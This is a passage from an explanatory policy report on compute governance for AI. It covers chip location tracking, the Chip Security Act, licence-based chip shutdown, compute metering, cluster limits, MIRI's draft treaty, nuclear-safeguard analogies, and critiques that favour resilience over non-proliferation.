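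On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. The tool estimates a GPU's location from server readings and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News. The tool covers just over 100,000 GPUs, less than 2 percent of the 5.9 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026 alone.

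The requirement would help most in a case like Megaspeed's, where Nvidia had to send people to warehouses to look for 50,000 chips. It does little about a buyer who never meant to install the program. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company whose customers in Malaysia will adopt the tool if it helps them get approval. He worries, though, that the new rules end up "vilifying an entire region".

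The US Congress may soon make such checks compulsory. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that members introduced the act in May 2025 and that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a Supermicro co-founder with smuggling. On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Congress had not voted on the package by 4 December.

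The "or" in that requirement could let exporters comply without any change to the chips, if the final law keeps the options in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025). That draft accepted timed signals, but also periodic on-site audits, or a certificate from an American-based company that all its chips were accounted for. The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, who supports the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not said this in writing.

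The same package includes two other bills. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking machines and give allied countries 150 days to align their rules. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that location checks would let the United States export more, because officials could approve sales to risky countries without losing track of the chips.

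### Licences that expire

Somebody has to act on the result of a location check, whereas a chip that needs a renewable licence would stop by default unless the licence is renewed. The manufacturer builds in a counter and a public key, a number that can confirm a signature but can't create one. When the counter runs low, the chip generates a random number, and the owner passes it to the licensing authority. The authority signs that number together with a new allowance, using a private key that only it holds. The chip confirms the signature and refills its counter. Because the random number is different each time, an old licence can't be reused. The owner can carry the messages on a memory stick, so the scheme works even in a data centre with no internet connection.

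If the authority refuses, the chip stops or slows down when the allowance runs out. In a RAND design that Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip falls to 1 percent of its normal performance. A cluster of 20,000 H100s would then do the work of 200, and a ten-week training run would take 19 years.

With a two-week licence, a government could halt a training run within two weeks, but a fault at the licensing office could also shut down a hospital's computers in the same time. A longer licence makes such accidents less likely but a deliberate stop slower.

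Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by paying, so the basic technique exists. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, think a firmware version could reach existing chips within a year, but concede that it would resist tampering poorly. A version that holds up against a determined owner needs new hardware. The researcher James Petrie has proposed spreading up to 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each able to disable the circuits around it. At 40,000 transistors each they would take up

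10,000 × 40,000 / 80 billion = 0.5 percent

of the transistors in an H100. Ansari doubts that such small blocks leave room for defences against someone who measures or disturbs the chip's power supply.

How well any built-in control holds depends on who owns the chip. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of owner:

| Owner | Likely methods | Prospects for the control |
|---|---|---|
| A company avoiding fees or reports | Altered firmware, disguised workloads | Good, with signed firmware and a secure start-up |
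| A well-funded group in a permissive country | Extracting secrets or upsetting the licence check on selected chips | Mixed, and better if a sealed enclosure protects the chip |
| A state with its own chip laboratories | Editing circuits, or planting a flaw during production | Poor for a single chip, but editing thousands is impractical |

A planted flaw is the most serious of these because it would affect every chip in a production run. Ansari concludes that tamper-proof chips are the wrong goal, because it would be enough if cheating cost companies more than complying and if a state that attacked its own chips left evidence for inspectors to find.

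### Counting operations

A meter would show how much computation went into a model. The H100 already has counters for this, but they are meant for debugging, and firmware can access them. In the more secure designs, a second processor sits in a sealed box with the AI chip and monitors everything that goes in or out. Whenever the chip passes on a result, the second processor attaches a signed receipt for the number of operations used to produce it. The count accumulates from chip to chip, so if three chips each contribute 10^23 operations, the receipt for the combined result shows 3 × 10^23, and the receipt for a finished model shows the total for the whole training run. If a chip were about to exceed the permitted total, the second processor would halt it.

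Receipts are better than a simple cap on each chip, which a developer could avoid by splitting the training run among more chips. But a developer could still evade the limit through distillation, by training a large model above it, never releasing that model, and using its outputs to train a smaller one whose receipts show training within the limit. Metering would reveal this only if it also covered the large model's training.

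Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop metering, and another 4 years to get enough metered chips into use. If work began now, meters would become common between 2032 and 2034. By then China may have its own extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and the few companies that can now be made to install meters may have Chinese competitors that can't be made to do so.

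### Small clusters and training over many sites

Another proposal would limit how many chips can work together. Chips within an authorised group would exchange data at full speed, but the connection to any chip outside the group would carry less than 1 gigabyte per second. The chips in a training run exchange results constantly, so the limit should make large runs impractically slow.

The arithmetic depends on how often the groups have to exchange results. A model with 100 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 200 gigabytes, so sending a full set of updates over one such connection takes 200 seconds. Ordinary training does this every few seconds, and the limit would stop it. But newer methods let each group train separately for a while before it shares its progress. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that its developers trained across several continents, exchanged updates only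 once every 38 minutes, or 2,280 seconds. At that interval, the slow connection would lengthen the run by

200 / 2,280 ≈ 9 percent.

For a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, the same exchange would take about 93 minutes. The limit would slow training far more, although developers can compress the updates and keep training while sending them. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research from Google DeepMind that cut the bandwidth needed a hundredfold with similar results, and they regard limits on clusters as increasingly doubtful. Nobody has publicly shown that such methods work for a frontier model.

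Training over many sites also weakens controls that depend on noticing one huge data centre. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, took about 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which a developer disguises a run of that size as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations at different cloud companies. Each company would see a customer well below any reporting limit. The companies could detect the run by sharing records, but they are competitors and their customers expect confidentiality.

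Even so, spreading out the chips doesn't reduce how many a developer needs, and somebody has to buy them. Records of who owns each chip are therefore a better defence against this kind of training than limits on cables.

### The Pause Button

Al Ramiah and colleagues combine these mechanisms into what they call a Compute Pause Button, a system for stopping all training runs above a set size. Companies would keep their chips, but every high-performance chip would get an identifier at the factory, and an international registry would record its owner, location and declared use. Cloud companies would check the identity and purpose of large customers. Governments would also limit how many chips factories may produce, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly quotas for controlled medicines.

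Auditors would compare the registry with factory output, customs papers and data centre logs, and make surprise visits. If a country refused to take part, the others would deny it chips, lithography machines, design software and firmware updates. The international body could set standards and raise alarms, but it probably could not punish states itself.

The proposal leaves the exact limits to experts, who would lower them as training became more efficient. It mentions two figures from earlier regulation, 10^25 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. A cluster of that speed has about 50,000 H100s and, at 40 percent of peak speed, would pass 10^25 operations in three days. A cluster a hundredth of that size would get there in under ten months, so inspectors enforcing the training limit would have to check clusters far below the cluster limit.

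### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted a stricter treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require developers to declare runs above 10^22. Clusters equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to be in declared, monitored facilities. People could keep using existing AI models.

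The limit of 16 makes sense given the ban, because 16 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed would need two and a half years to do 10^24 operations. But three such clusters working together could reach that total in about ten months, using as much power as a few dozen homes. The draft treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, so this would be illegal, but inspectors would have to discover it. 16 H200s, which count as 16 H100s, are just enough to run one copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the treaty could prevent a successor to that model while leaving copies of it running unregistered.

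The ban would also cover far more than superintelligence. Training GPT-4, a 2023 model, took about 20 times as many operations as the draft would allow. MIRI chose a low limit because better methods keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires, and the draft would restrict research into such methods for the same reason. The restriction on research would be much harder to verify, since a researcher can do much of this work with a notebook and a small computer.

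Inspectors would visit the declared facilities, count the chips, and check that the chips were doing the work their owners claimed. They could, for instance, measure power and network traffic, or rerun a sample of the work and compare the results. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would help find undeclared sites. Members would deny chips to countries outside the treaty. If one of those countries kept working towards superintelligence, members could respond with sabotage and, as a last resort, military attacks on its data centres.

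The threat to bomb data centres is the most controversial part of the draft treaty, and it is hard to avoid because a state that expects a decisive advantage from superintelligence won't give it up to escape a trade ban. But threatening a country that has nuclear weapons is believable only if leaders fear superintelligence more than nuclear war. Few governments appear to now. If they did, the United States and China would have a strong reason to stop developing it even without the threat, and the treaty would mainly assure each that the other had stopped too.

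### Chips already sold

None of the 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had bought by the end of 2025 contains a secure meter or off-switch. Normally, growth would soon make old chips unimportant. If the world's compute doubles every nine months, the share in chips sold before a new requirement is

old share = 2^(−months since the requirement / 9).

After four years of growth, old chips' share of the total falls to about 2.5 percent. But a pause that limits chip production would end that growth, so old chips would remain a large part of the total until they wore out. A requirement on new hardware therefore works best if it begins years before anyone wants to pause.

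Governments could have existing chips fitted with sealed modules or new firmware, but only if they can find the chips and the owners cooperate. Smugglers and their customers would hide their chips and refuse to cooperate. For the first years of any pause, inspectors would have to rely on purchase records, power use and visits to buildings.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Both proposals borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations to weapons. Its inspectors compare a country's records with the material on site, put seals and cameras on stores, and take dust samples that can reveal secret enrichment. Chip production, like uranium enrichment, depends on rare equipment that few organizations control. The record on nuclear weapons is also encouraging. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to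 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but nine countries have them today.

The comparison with nuclear controls is weaker when it comes to what is counted, uranium in one case and compute in the other. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and physics keeps that figure from changing much, but the compute needed for a dangerous model falls every year. Uranium also leaves traces, while a finished training run leaves only a file, which a thief could copy many times, unlike a stolen bomb.

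Scale is another difference. The world has a few hundred nuclear power reactors, and governments run or closely supervise most of them. Nvidia alone makes millions of AI chips a year, which private companies use for purposes ranging from advertising to medicine. Inspecting every chip would be impossible, so any scheme would have to concentrate on large sites.

Nuclear safeguards also show what happens when a country refuses to comply. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors who were visiting its declared sites, and the world learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then gained wider powers to visit undeclared sites in countries that agreed. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, despite sanctions. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons to a handful of extra countries counts as a success, but MIRI would consider the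 same result for superintelligence a failure, because it believes that a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone.

A chip licence would give somebody the power to switch off a country's data centres from abroad, which the IAEA has never been able to do with reactors. Ansari expects countries that import chips to reject this for political reasons, however good the engineering. One suggestion is to require several governments to approve each licence. Any one of them could then stop everybody's chips if approval must be unanimous, while a majority could stop the minority's if a majority vote is enough.

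### What compute governance could cost

Sastry and colleagues, who made the original case for governing compute, also warned of the dangers of doing so. Records of what customers do with chips could expose personal information and trade secrets. Restrictions could hold back useful research and products. The largest danger is concentration of power, since a government that decides who may use compute could use a registry to favour allies or hamper opponents. Big AI companies might also welcome rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

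They recommend five safeguards. Governments should exempt small-scale computing and ordinary computers, use methods that reveal as little as possible about customers, and reserve compute controls for dangers so serious that acting after the harm would be too late. Governments should also regularly review which chips the rules cover, and limit officials' powers by law, with fair procedures for those affected.

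The first safeguard conflicts directly with MIRI's limit. Sixteen H100s make up two ordinary AI servers, and many universities and hospitals own more. Raising the limit to spare them would let a developer hide much larger runs. The timed location check does best by these standards because it reveals roughly where a chip is but not what it is doing. Metering reveals much more, although receipts could in principle prove that a total is below the limit without disclosing the model.

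### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so keeping AI from spreading would take ever more intrusive controls. Malicious developers would ignore licensing rules, so the rules would restrict only honest ones. They also argue that the attempt would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. If everyone depends on two or three models, a flaw in one of them affects everyone.

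Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand misuse and recover from it. Defenders can put much of the protection at the points an attack has to get past. For example, email filters stop fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them, and companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws in their own software. These measures work whether an attacker uses an open model, smuggled chips or no AI at all, and they don't require anyone to know where every chip is.

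This is a good answer to the many harms for which defences exist. It is less convincing when an attack is easy to carry out but defending against it takes a long time, as with outdated hospital scanners. A new virus could also spread around the world before anyone had a vaccine. Narayanan and Kapoor's case also depends on their view that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, and stay under human control. MIRI thinks neither will be true of superintelligence, and defences such as email filters would not protect against it.

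Helen Toner of CSET proposes a middle course in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She agrees that dangerous abilities will spread, but points out that they usually appear first in a few expensive models. She calls the time before others catch up an adaptation buffer and, like AISI with its preparation period, wants governments to use it to build defences. The case for measures as drastic as a chip licence or a global pause then depends on whether any dangers would be unsurvivable even with the best preparation.
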